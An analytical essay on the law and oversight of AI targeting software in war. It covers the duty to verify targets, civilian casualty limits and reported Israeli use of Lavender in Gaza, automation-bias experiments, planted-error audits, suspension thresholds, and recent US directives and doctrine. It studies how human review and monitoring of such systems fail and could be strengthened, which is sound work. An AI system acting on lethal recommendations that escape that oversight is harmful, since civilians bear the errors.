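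The Protocol doesn't say how much doubt is enough to forbid an attack. If any doubt were enough, nearly every air strike would be banned, so states and courts have looked for a less strict standard. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that the rule about people applies when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, whether an attacker could reasonably have believed that the person was a combatant. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* long disputed that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status. Since July 2023 it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

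None of these formulas contains a percentage, so meeting a score threshold cannot by itself satisfy the rule on doubt. The rule also concerns the specific person or building to be attacked. If a sample shows that 90 percent of a system's flags are correct, each name on the list starts with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and only examining the individual case can reduce that chance.

### What a reasonable commander may rely on

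Courts judge a commander's decision on the information available at the time, not on what investigators learn afterwards. General Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary on what he knew. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

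A commander may therefore rely on software that turns out to be wrong, just as with a human report. But according to Trabucco and Larsen, a commander has a duty to disregard outputs that are consistently wrong, and to stop using the system once there is reasonable doubt about its reliability, even if a higher headquarters has ordered its use. They advise Denmark to tell its commanders how a system was trained and tested and what its risks are.

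Reliance also seems unreasonable if the commander uses the software in conditions where it hasn't been tested, can't find out how old its data are, or sets aside contrary evidence because the score is high. It matters less that no one can trace how a neural network reached its output, because officers can't reconstruct how an experienced analyst reached a judgment either, though they can ask for the evidence and check it.

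The case is harder when a senior officer receives a report that doesn't mention that an algorithm produced its main finding, as the Washington Post's sources said happened in Israel. The officer may have acted reasonably on the information available. But a committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. Commanders who let such reports circulate therefore can't easily use the omission as a defense.

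### A building with a high score

In a hypothetical case, software gives a building a score of 0.92 as a weapons store. A five-year-old database entry lists the building as a place where an armed group kept rockets. There is no recent imagery.

The target officer has to find out what the score is based on. Without recent images, the software could only have used old ones, the database entry and perhaps signals such as nearby phone calls. If the score comes mostly from the entry, the score and the entry count as one piece of evidence that is five years old.

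Suppose one in ten such sites goes out of military use each year. Even if the entry was certainly correct when somebody wrote it, the chance that the building is still a weapons store five years later is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, while the screen still shows 0.92.

A new photograph could change that estimate considerably. Suppose guards or military vehicles are visible at 60 percent of active stores and 5 percent of converted buildings. A photograph showing them would raise the chance that the building is an active store from 59 to about 95 percent. Suppose also that signs of civilian life, such as a playground, are visible at 5 percent of active stores and 60 percent of converted buildings. A photograph showing those signs instead would lower the chance from 59 to about 11 percent.

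The building isn't going to move, and a drone could photograph it tomorrow. Waiting would do little military harm and may save the lives of everyone inside, so the duty to verify requires the commander to get the photograph first. Approving the strike without it would be unreasonable, whatever score the AI system gave the target.

If cloud or air defences rule out a photograph for a week, the staff may have done everything feasible for now, but the chance is still 59 percent. Completing the feasible checks does not make a target lawful. If the building was originally a house or a school, the commander has to presume civilian use and wait or look for other evidence. But a fresh report from soldiers that somebody is firing rockets from the yard could justify an attack within minutes, if the other rules allow one. That report does not depend on the database, and the score would add almost nothing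 to it.

### Limits on expected civilian casualties

A strike on a verified target can still kill civilians. Staffs estimate how many it will probably kill, and many forces set a number above which a more senior officer must decide. American officers have called this number the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to the New York Times, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them.

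Such a number determines who may approve a strike, but not whether the strike is proportionate, because it leaves out the military advantage. With a limit of 20, a junior officer could approve an attack on a warehouse guard that is expected to kill three civilians, even if the guard will be alone on a road the next morning. That attack would probably be unlawful, though it is far below the limit. An attack expected to kill 25 civilians would exceed the limit, but it might be lawful if it stopped a missile unit about to fire on a city.

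+972's sources said that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant whom Lavender had marked. They said it several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. The New York Times, in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), reported that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians per strike. In earlier Gaza conflicts, officers could sometimes endanger up to five and only rarely ten or more. The newspaper also reported that the military set a total limit of 500 endangered civilians a day, dropped it after two days, and tightened the rules from November.

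The daily limit addressed a gap in per-strike limits. If software lets a staff find ten times as many targets, its officers are allowed to endanger ten times as many civilians, even though no single strike exceeds the limit.

The estimates were also uncertain. According to +972's sources, a program took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. A house with ten residents in a half-empty district was counted as holding five people. But families tend to leave together. If every house had ten residents and half the families left, half the houses would still hold ten people and the rest would be empty. The program would count five people in each, so every house would fall within a limit of seven, including the ones with ten people still at home. One source described a strike on a house where several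 families were sheltering without the army's knowledge.

The Israeli military told the Guardian in April 2024 that it does not carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm is excessive. It said its procedures require assessing each target individually and do not set the acceptable harm by category. It acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its methods had consistently complied with the law. It cited the scale of Hamas's attack, the group's practice of hiding among civilians and its tunnel network.

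The military is right that a casualty limit of 20 is not an order to kill 20 people, and officers can still assess each attack individually under such a limit. But an officer with a long list of targets can end up checking only that the estimate is below the limit. The strike files would show how often this happened if officers had to record the advantage they expected from each attack and why it justified the harm.

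### Whether better tools raise the standard

Better equipment makes more precautions feasible, so the law may require more of those who have it. The committee on NATO's 1999 campaign wrote that a commander must direct forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets properly. Trabucco and Larsen expect AI to increase the demand for certainty in targeting, because people will expect more precision from better technology. If an army's software can compare yesterday's satellite image with a five-year-old database entry in seconds, a commander would struggle to justify skipping the comparison.

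The main reply is that this punishes armies for improving their equipment. Two forces might attack the same building on the same evidence, and only the one that owned the software would have broken the law by skipping a check. Armies might then hesitate to buy such tools. Trabucco and Larsen also warn that commanders could become too cautious, with slower validation and lawyers repeating each other's work.

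This reply leaves out the rule on doubt, which applies to both forces. The army without the software must still hold its fire on a building it can't verify while serious doubt remains. The army with the software can resolve some of those doubts and lawfully attack where the other must wait. In return, it has to use the tool whether the evidence supports an attack or weighs against it.

Workload is a more difficult objection, because a staff with faster software has more proposals to check and less time for each. Wolf accepts that a check has a military disadvantage if it reduces the number of targets a staff can process, and the law allows commanders to take that into account. How much weight it deserves depends on why the staff is in a hurry. When a rocket crew is about to fire, a commander has only minutes. When a staff has a list of 500 buildings that will still be there next week, it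 is under pressure only because it wants to strike them quickly, which is a much weaker reason to skip a photograph.

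## What human review of a recommendation can catch

When software proposes a target, verification often consists of one analyst or officer accepting or rejecting it. This second check can also fail, because the reviewer may accept wrong recommendations or reject right ones. Testers could measure the share of wrong recommendations accepted and the share of right ones rejected, as they do for software, but armed forces don't appear to publish these rates.

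### Checks that share their data

Suppose software proposes 1,000 people as targets and 100 of them are not fighters, which is about the error rate that +972 Magazine's sources gave for Lavender. A reviewer rejects 80 percent of the non-fighters and, by mistake, 10 percent of the fighters. If the reviewer has separate evidence about each person, the reviewer approves 810 fighters and 20 non-fighters.

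Now suppose that 70 of the 100 mistakes come from a fault in data that the reviewer also uses. These 70 people bought phones that once belonged to militants, and the reviewer's file consists of calls and locations from the same phones. In that file they look exactly like fighters, so the reviewer rejects them only as often as fighters, 10 percent of the time:

wrong names approved = 70 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.2 = 69

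| Who reviews the 1,000 names | Fighters approved | Others approved | Share of approved names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One reviewer with separate evidence | 810 | 20 | 2.4% |
| One reviewer with the software's data | 810 | 69 | 7.8% |
| Two reviewers in turn, both with the software's data | 729 | 58 | 7.4% |
| One reviewer who rejects 30% of all names, right or wrong | 630 | 70 | 10% |

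A reviewer who has only the software's data approves more than three times as many wrong names as an equally careful reviewer with separate evidence. Adding a second reviewer with the same file hardly helps, and means the force misses another 81 fighters. General distrust of the software shortens the list, which spares some people, but the remaining names are no more likely to be correct than before.

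A reviewer may not notice when two parts of a recommendation rely on the same data. According to The Washington Post, Israeli software estimated civilian harm in Gaza by combining drone footage with signals from smartphones connecting to cell towers. If phone data also placed a suspect in a building, a fault in that data could distort both the case for striking the building and the estimate of how many people the strike would kill.

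War on the Rocks (2026) also describes a "triage trap", in which the system filters out competing hypotheses and presents a single best target. An analyst who sees "weapons store", but not that "bakery" was a close second, has less reason to check whether the building is a bakery.

### Two Patriot accidents and an airliner

In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in two friendly-fire accidents, one of which involved a Royal Air Force Tornado. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. In their account, an error in an automated decision aid started a cascade of human and machine failures, which the established practice of favouring the automated settings made worse.

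An air-defence crew that knows an aircraft only through the battery's own sensors has the same data as the software. To catch a misidentification, the crew needs another source, such as a controller who knows which friendly aircraft are returning. An operator who follows a standing procedure to trust the automatic setting isn't necessarily biased or careless, so training that operator to be more sceptical would not fix the procedure.

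People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own mistaken judgment instead. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

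### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of the experiments, published in a journal in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised five times. They then classified ten more, with parts of each aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. After most answers they received advice, right or wrong at random, from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. Participants could then change their answer.

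Participants changed their answers after receiving advice 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for people with the most. A little familiarity with AI may lead to more reliance on it than none. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, though. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

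In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed its advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

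The study names military education as a likely cause, but it can't establish this. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of public exposure to AI. The cadets also got 77 percent right in practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, although the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which the study counts as algorithm aversion. That figure seems to overstate distrust, because it probably includes trials in which cadets already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about what one would expect if every easier round with AI advice were counted.

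For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when many civilians might die. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The difference between human and machine sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

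This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers trust a recommendation more because a machine made it, but weaker evidence that they catch the machine's mistakes. A reviewer can approve fewer AI proposals without being better at telling wrong ones from right ones, like the reviewer in the table who rejects 30 percent of everything. The comparison also wouldn't show whether participants trusted both the AI and the human officers too much. Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations.

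In an Australian study, AI labels made no significant difference to trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed 54 trainees 12 video clips each, and later showed blurred versions to another 27. The trainees played gunners protecting a patrol and had to decide whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. The object in the person's hand mattered far more than the label. In one series of clear clips, the estimated chance of a right decision was 94 percent when the person held a rifle but only 32 percent when the person held an oddly shaped camera, which means about two-thirds of the trainees would have shot someone holding a camera. The trainees mostly remained confident even when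 they were wrong.

The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect of the labels. The trainees could also see the scene for themselves, unlike an analyst who has only a score and a phone number. In another experiment, however, people deferred to AI in simulated lethal decisions even after explicit warnings about its limits, according to the Houston Herald.

The aircraft experiments probably understate the problem because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had a judgment to defend. An analyst who opens a file already marked "militant" has made no such judgment. None of these experiments reproduced a shift of several hundred cases with a commander waiting for the list. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more experienced officers, at US war colleges, about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic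 decisions, but the survey did not cover how well they find its errors.

### Twenty seconds and thirty minutes

In the +972 investigation excerpted by Longreads (2024), one unnamed Israeli officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked. This is the best-known figure for the length of a review. Fortune (2024) repeated it, along with the investigation's peak of 37,000 names, but said it could not verify either claim.

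Kahn and colleagues consider it likely incorrect that analysts reviewed Lavender's recommendations in seconds. Citing the Washington Post, they say that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Both accounts could be true, because if a commander accepts weak evidence, an analyst may need only 20 seconds to confirm that it is there. The Post's reporting on reduced checks supports the claim that the checks were superficial, but not any particular number of seconds.

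Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. The table compares this with spending half an hour on each name, an assumed length that gives a reviewer time to look at the underlying records but not to collect much new information.

| Caseload | Time per case | Staff-hours | People needed on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37,000 names | 20 seconds | 206 | 17 for one day |
| 37,000 names | 30 minutes | 18,500 | 100 for about 15 days |
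| 1,000 targets | 30 minutes | 500 | 42 for one day |
| 5,000 targets | 30 minutes | 2,500 | 208 for one day |

An Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having people review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. That may have been true with the staff and deadline he had, but a hundred analysts could have spent half an hour on each person on Lavender's list in about two weeks. Commanders control how much time is available for review, because they decide how many people to assign and how soon to strike.

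The 1,000 targets in the table are from the first day of the Iran war. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize about that many in 24 hours. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* gives about 1,000 as the number *struck* in that time. Nobody can calculate a rejection rate from these figures. If both were right and covered the same targets, reviewers would have rejected almost nothing, but it is more likely that the sources use one round number for two stages of the process and that planners had also prepared many targets before the war.

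Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 staff-hours, or about 21 people working for 24 hours straight. That is a small number of people for Central Command, but about as many as the whole targeting cell in the Army's Maven exercises. A cell of 20 people, each working one 12-hour shift, would have about 14 minutes per target if they did nothing else.

Kane and Chaudhry also cite Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Spending half an hour reviewing each would take about 15 people on 12-hour shifts, but the number of reviews may differ from the number of strikes, because several strikes may hit one target and staffs also review targets they never attack. Their figure of 5,000, which comes from the book *Project Maven*, is the number of targets the program can now handle in a day. It doesn't count strikes or completed reviews.

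Pressure to produce targets quickly tends to grow during a war. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks a force is running through its prepared list of targets, and commanders start to ask how fast the staff can generate more. Analysts have had the least time to build files on these later targets.

### Making review more effective

The most promising change is to give the reviewer evidence that the software did not use, such as a new photograph or a report from an informant. The calculation above shows why, and a 2025 review of research on automation bias, cited by Kahn and colleagues, offers some experimental support. It found that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. A simpler version is to hide the score until the analyst has read the raw records and written down a judgment. This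 would stop the score from influencing how the analyst reads the records, but it wouldn't expose a fault in them.

Reviewers should also see how old the data are and how well the system has been tested. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. This information affects how much reviewers trust a system in general, but it doesn't help them spot the case in which a well-tested system is wrong. A date beside each record is more useful, because a reviewer who sees that an entry is old can ask for a new image. According to preliminary findings, an old entry was to blame for the Minab strike.

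More explanation isn't always better. Detailed information removed the Israeli participants' preference for human sources, and the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that this information led to more thoughtful evaluations. But Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The Modern War Institute also warns of omission errors, in which leaders fail to act because the system made no recommendation. An analyst might, for instance, take the absence of a "school" marker to mean that there is no school. The aircraft experiments did not test for omission errors.

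Many organisations would ask reviewers to write down their reasons. None of the military experiments tested this, and the benefit probably depends on the question. Reviewers can answer "Why is this a target?" by copying the software's summary. If they had to give the best evidence that the person is a civilian, and one fact that didn't come from the software, it would be harder to answer without opening the file.

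Planted test cases could provide the missing error rate. A supervisor mixes recommendations known to be wrong into the daily list and counts how many the reviewers reject. If one reviewer catches 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 36 and 81 percent. If a team catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. The test cases should resemble the system's real mistakes, such as linking a phone to someone who no longer carries it. The supervisor must also have a reliable way to remove any that a reviewer approves.

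Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. An earlier research review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. That makes a good system harder to supervise, because a reviewer who has seen 200 right answers in a row stops expecting a wrong one. Planted errors would interrupt such runs, but their benefit is inferred from this finding, and the experiments did not test them on targeting staff.

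A limit on the number of recommendations would enforce the time set aside for each review. Forty analysts who each spend ten hours a day on half-hour reviews can handle 800 cases a day, so the software should send them no more than that. The experimental support for a limit is indirect. Participants in the nine-country study relied more on advice in the harder rounds, but in those rounds they had less time and more features were hidden, so the effect of time alone is unclear. A limit would also need an exception for urgent cases, such as a rocket crew about to fire.

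Shereshevsky gives another reason to limit volume that is unrelated to errors. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces used to leave many alone because they couldn't find or strike them all. In his illustration, a human staff identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 a day. Even a perfect reviewer would then approve far more destruction than before. He and Yuval Shany suggest presuming that a strike is illegal if it relied on such software and would exceed a fixed level of civilian harm. Alternatively, they suggest allowing civilian harm in these strikes only for high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that these limits could encourage fighters to hide among civilians, and that armies might have caused as much destruction without the software.

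Finally, reviewers need to be able to reject a recommendation without damaging their careers. The experiments offer little direct evidence on this, because participants did not answer to a commander. But +972's source B. described superiors pressing for more targets, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that orders to trust an algorithm more than it deserves would cause errors even among unbiased people. A supervisor can look for signs of this pressure in the records. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the chance that 50 in a row are all correct is about half a percent, so an analyst who approves that many in a row has almost certainly missed something. A quota for rejections would be a poor remedy, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good recommendations at random.

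### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Governments often answer concerns about AI targeting by pointing out that a human is "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each strike. An article in *JUSTICE* (2026) defends Israel's system on these grounds. Legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the suggested targets in a "Target Room", and only a military commander can decide to use force. The author concludes that AI tools have not changed the principles on which the military operates.

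In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that this kind of approval gives AI targeting only the appearance of legitimacy. To decide whether someone is a lawful target, an officer needs to understand the circumstances, such as what a civilian who helps an armed group is doing at that moment. She argues that software that turns phone and sensor data into a finished target profile removes this context, so signing off on the profile is no longer a legal judgment. She does not object to software that only displays the information for the officer to assess.

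Her argument applies when reviewers check only whether the target is male. It does not hold for all software that proposes targets, because an analyst who can open the underlying records and has time to read them can recover much of the context. But the person with the authority to refuse a strike may know less about the evidence than the analyst who passed it on, as the Post's account of Israeli commanders suggests.

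Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Marijan argues that commanders and operators need training, time, authority and institutional support to question a recommendation, and wants states to document their decisions so that independent reviewers can trace them.

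Defenders of human review can fairly cite the experiments against the charge that people simply obey machines, but the experiments don't show that any particular staff reviews its targets properly. To show that its own staff does, a military could record how long reviewers spend on each case, what evidence they open and how many planted errors they catch, and let an outside auditor see the results.

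## Limiting or suspending a fielded system

Analysts who review recommendations one by one will miss some mistakes, especially faults in data they share with the software. A command can also restrict what its staff may use the system for, or suspend it until somebody has found and fixed the fault. It helps to write down the conditions for restricting or suspending the system before a campaign starts, because commanders in the middle of one will usually have a reason to keep using it.

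### Ways to restrict use

| Restriction | Example | Error it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The software may suggest sites to photograph but not nominate targets | Relying on a model for decisions that need a lower error rate than its tests showed | Analysts have to build the case for each target themselves |
| Target type | Vehicles in open country, but no buildings | Mistakes about objects that civilians also use | The enemy can shelter in the excluded types |
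| Place | Only the region where testers measured the errors | Unfamiliar roofs and vehicles, or a lower share of real targets | No support in a new theatre until a local trial is finished |
| Age of data | No nomination from images more than 30 days old | Sites that have changed use | Drones and satellites have to return to old sites |
| Corroboration | At least one source that the software did not use | Faults in the software's own data | Real targets with a single source drop out |
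| Level of approval | A general must approve any strike on a home | Pressure on junior officers to produce targets | Delay, and an approver further from the evidence |
| Period | Approval lapses after 90 days | Gradual changes that nobody notices | Repeated tests, and a gap in use if they run late |

A single age limit won't suit every target. Suppose a command wants at least a 90 percent chance that a site is still in military use when aircraft attack it. If a constant share of such sites changes use in each period, then:

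maximum age in periods = ln(0.9) ÷ ln(1 − share that changes per period)

If one depot in ten changes use each year, evidence about a depot can be a year old. If a third of mobile launchers leave their positions every hour, evidence about a launcher can be only about 16 minutes old for the same risk of being out of date. The age limit also has to be counted from the date of the observation, because an entry that a clerk edited last week may describe what somebody saw five years ago.

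Moving approval to a higher rank is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Donald Rumsfeld approved every high-casualty strike that commanders sent him during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A senior officer may be under less pressure to fill a target list, but will reject a weak case only if the file shows its weaknesses.

An expiry date shifts the burden of proof from whoever wants to stop using a system, who would otherwise have to show that something is wrong, to whoever wants to continue, who has to show that it still works. If a fault appears at a random point in a 90-day approval, the staff uses the faulty system for an average of 45 days before the renewal test, which is 900 nominations at 20 a day. A fresh test of 300 images would take four analysts about a week, so most commands could manage a quarterly renewal.

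The Pentagon has recently used temporary approvals to speed up fielding. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in September 2026 to issue interim or time-limited approvals for counter-drone systems with low or manageable risk while the paperwork continues. A service cannot repeat a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, which makes refusing more work than approving. The memo doesn't cover targeting software, but a similar policy for that software would make it harder to insist on a new test.

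### What could trigger a suspension

A suspension requires a triggering event and someone with the authority to order it. Two public US Department of Defense documents contain relevant triggers: Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and the department's manual on operational testing of AI.

| Event | Who could order a stop | What the public US rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The program manager, by holding back the new version; a commander, by declining to use it | New tests when a weapon's software changes. For other AI, the program manager decides in advance which changes call for new tests, but the manual excludes generative AI |
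| Falling accuracy | The program manager or the commander | Monitoring and support for automatic alerts, but no published error rate at which use must stop |
| Serious incident | The theatre commander; the defense secretary for all commands | No known public rule that stops a decision support system |
| New theatre | The theatre commander | A new senior review if an autonomous weapon's operating environment differs substantially from the approved one; no known equivalent for decision support |

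Most of these rules call for new tests or a new review without suspending the system. A staff can keep using it under its old approval while testers work, unless someone orders the staff to stop.

A rule for suspending a system when its accuracy falls needs a numerical threshold. Suppose a command has approved a system that misidentifies 5 percent of the objects it flags. Each week, analysts determine whether 100 randomly chosen recommendations were correct, and the command suspends the system if ten or more were wrong. If the error rate hasn't changed, chance alone will trigger a suspension in 2.8 percent of weeks, or about once every eight months. If the rate has doubled to 10 percent, each check has a 55 percent chance of triggering a suspension, so the command will detect the change in just under two weeks on average. Lowering the limit to eight errors would raise that chance to 79 percent,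 but would also suspend a system whose error rate hasn't changed about once every eight weeks. The command has to choose between more false alarms and slower detection, and a commander who has already had two false alarms may be tempted to ignore the next one.

The weekly check also depends on somebody monitoring the system after it enters service. In October 2026, Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported on a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. The projects included tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some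 were at an early stage, so their teams may not have planned monitoring yet.

The Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets encourage real-time monitoring, but the GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. The division that manages training on them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

### Directive 3000.09 and the update due in September

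Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 and created a working group on autonomous weapons (Emmons, 2023, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*). The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

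Software that proposes targets to a person falls outside the directive, even if its proposals lead to far more strikes than any autonomous weapon carries out. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole AI-enabled "kill chain", including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for a more modest update of the existing definitions. If the directive covered targeting software, that software would have to be tested after changes and reviewed for new environments. The drafters would have to exclude ordinary intelligence tools, such as search engines, so that senior officials didn't have to review them too.

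President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December there was no public sign that he had done so. He may have issued an update without publishing it, although the 2023 version is public and a law passed that year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes within 30 days. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the revision could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare.

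Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up a command for the weapons that the directive covers. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November under which the command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. She lists deadlines for tasks that include nominating a commander and consulting Congress, but none for revising the directive.

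### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25, 2024) was meant to combine faster adoption with safeguards for human rights and safety. The White House published it with a framework that listed prohibited and high-impact uses. The framework banned agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained personnel, and from removing human control over steps critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. High-impact uses, which included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military action, required additional safeguards such as risk assessments and monitoring.

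The ban on casualty estimates is the closer of the two to everyday targeting. It barred a staff from using software for this task unless the software had been tested and trained people supervised it. A program that counted phones to estimate how many residents had left a neighbourhood would have needed such tests first.

NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. Its public text does not repeat the condition on casualty estimates. It forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy. The White House ordered a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, both within 90 days. Either could restore some of the old restrictions. The new policy is supposed to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate.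 Those rules require agencies to plan for discontinuing a high-impact system that performs badly, so they could supply the suspension trigger that NSPM-11 lacks.

The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It does not specify any event that would require corrective action. It also defines "AI incident response", covering preparation, detection and recovery, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. The memorandum is also meant to prevent suppliers from being able to disable a system, so the power to suspend one is supposed to rest with the government.

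According to the Council on Foreign Relations, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sees more continuity than change between the two memorandums because both keep humans responsible. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed, and the privacy group EPIC criticized the newer memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Horowitz is right about the general principle of accountability, but that principle alone leaves a target officer free to decide that an untested casualty estimate is good enough to use, which the 2024 framework did not allow.

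### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The military's joint targeting doctrine is closer to the staff's daily work than either presidential memorandum is. The Joint Staff approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June. The new edition isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, and the only public edition is from 2018.

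A new chapter on the future of targeting describes moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These passages describe a possible future and do not authorise the use of such systems now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

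The same edition adds material on reducing civilian harm and tells the military to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. An appendix makes commanders responsible for priorities and effects in their area, whatever automated tools they use. Bloomberg reports that the doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Bloomberg's article quotes no maximum age for data and no event that would trigger a system's suspension, though such rules could be elsewhere in the unpublished text or in individual commands' orders.

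When software only proposes strikes, officers can suspend them by not acting on the proposals, but if the software acts while people monitor it, an officer has to intervene in time to stop a strike. A rule that officers now apply to proposals, such as "reject if the image is older than 30 days", would then have to be built into the software as a block.

### What Congress has enacted and proposed

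The US Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* tightened reporting on autonomous weapons. It concerns notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09 and adds legal reviews to an existing provision on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. The notifications would let lawmakers see how often the Pentagon skips the senior review. The section doesn't forbid waivers or extend the directive to decision support.

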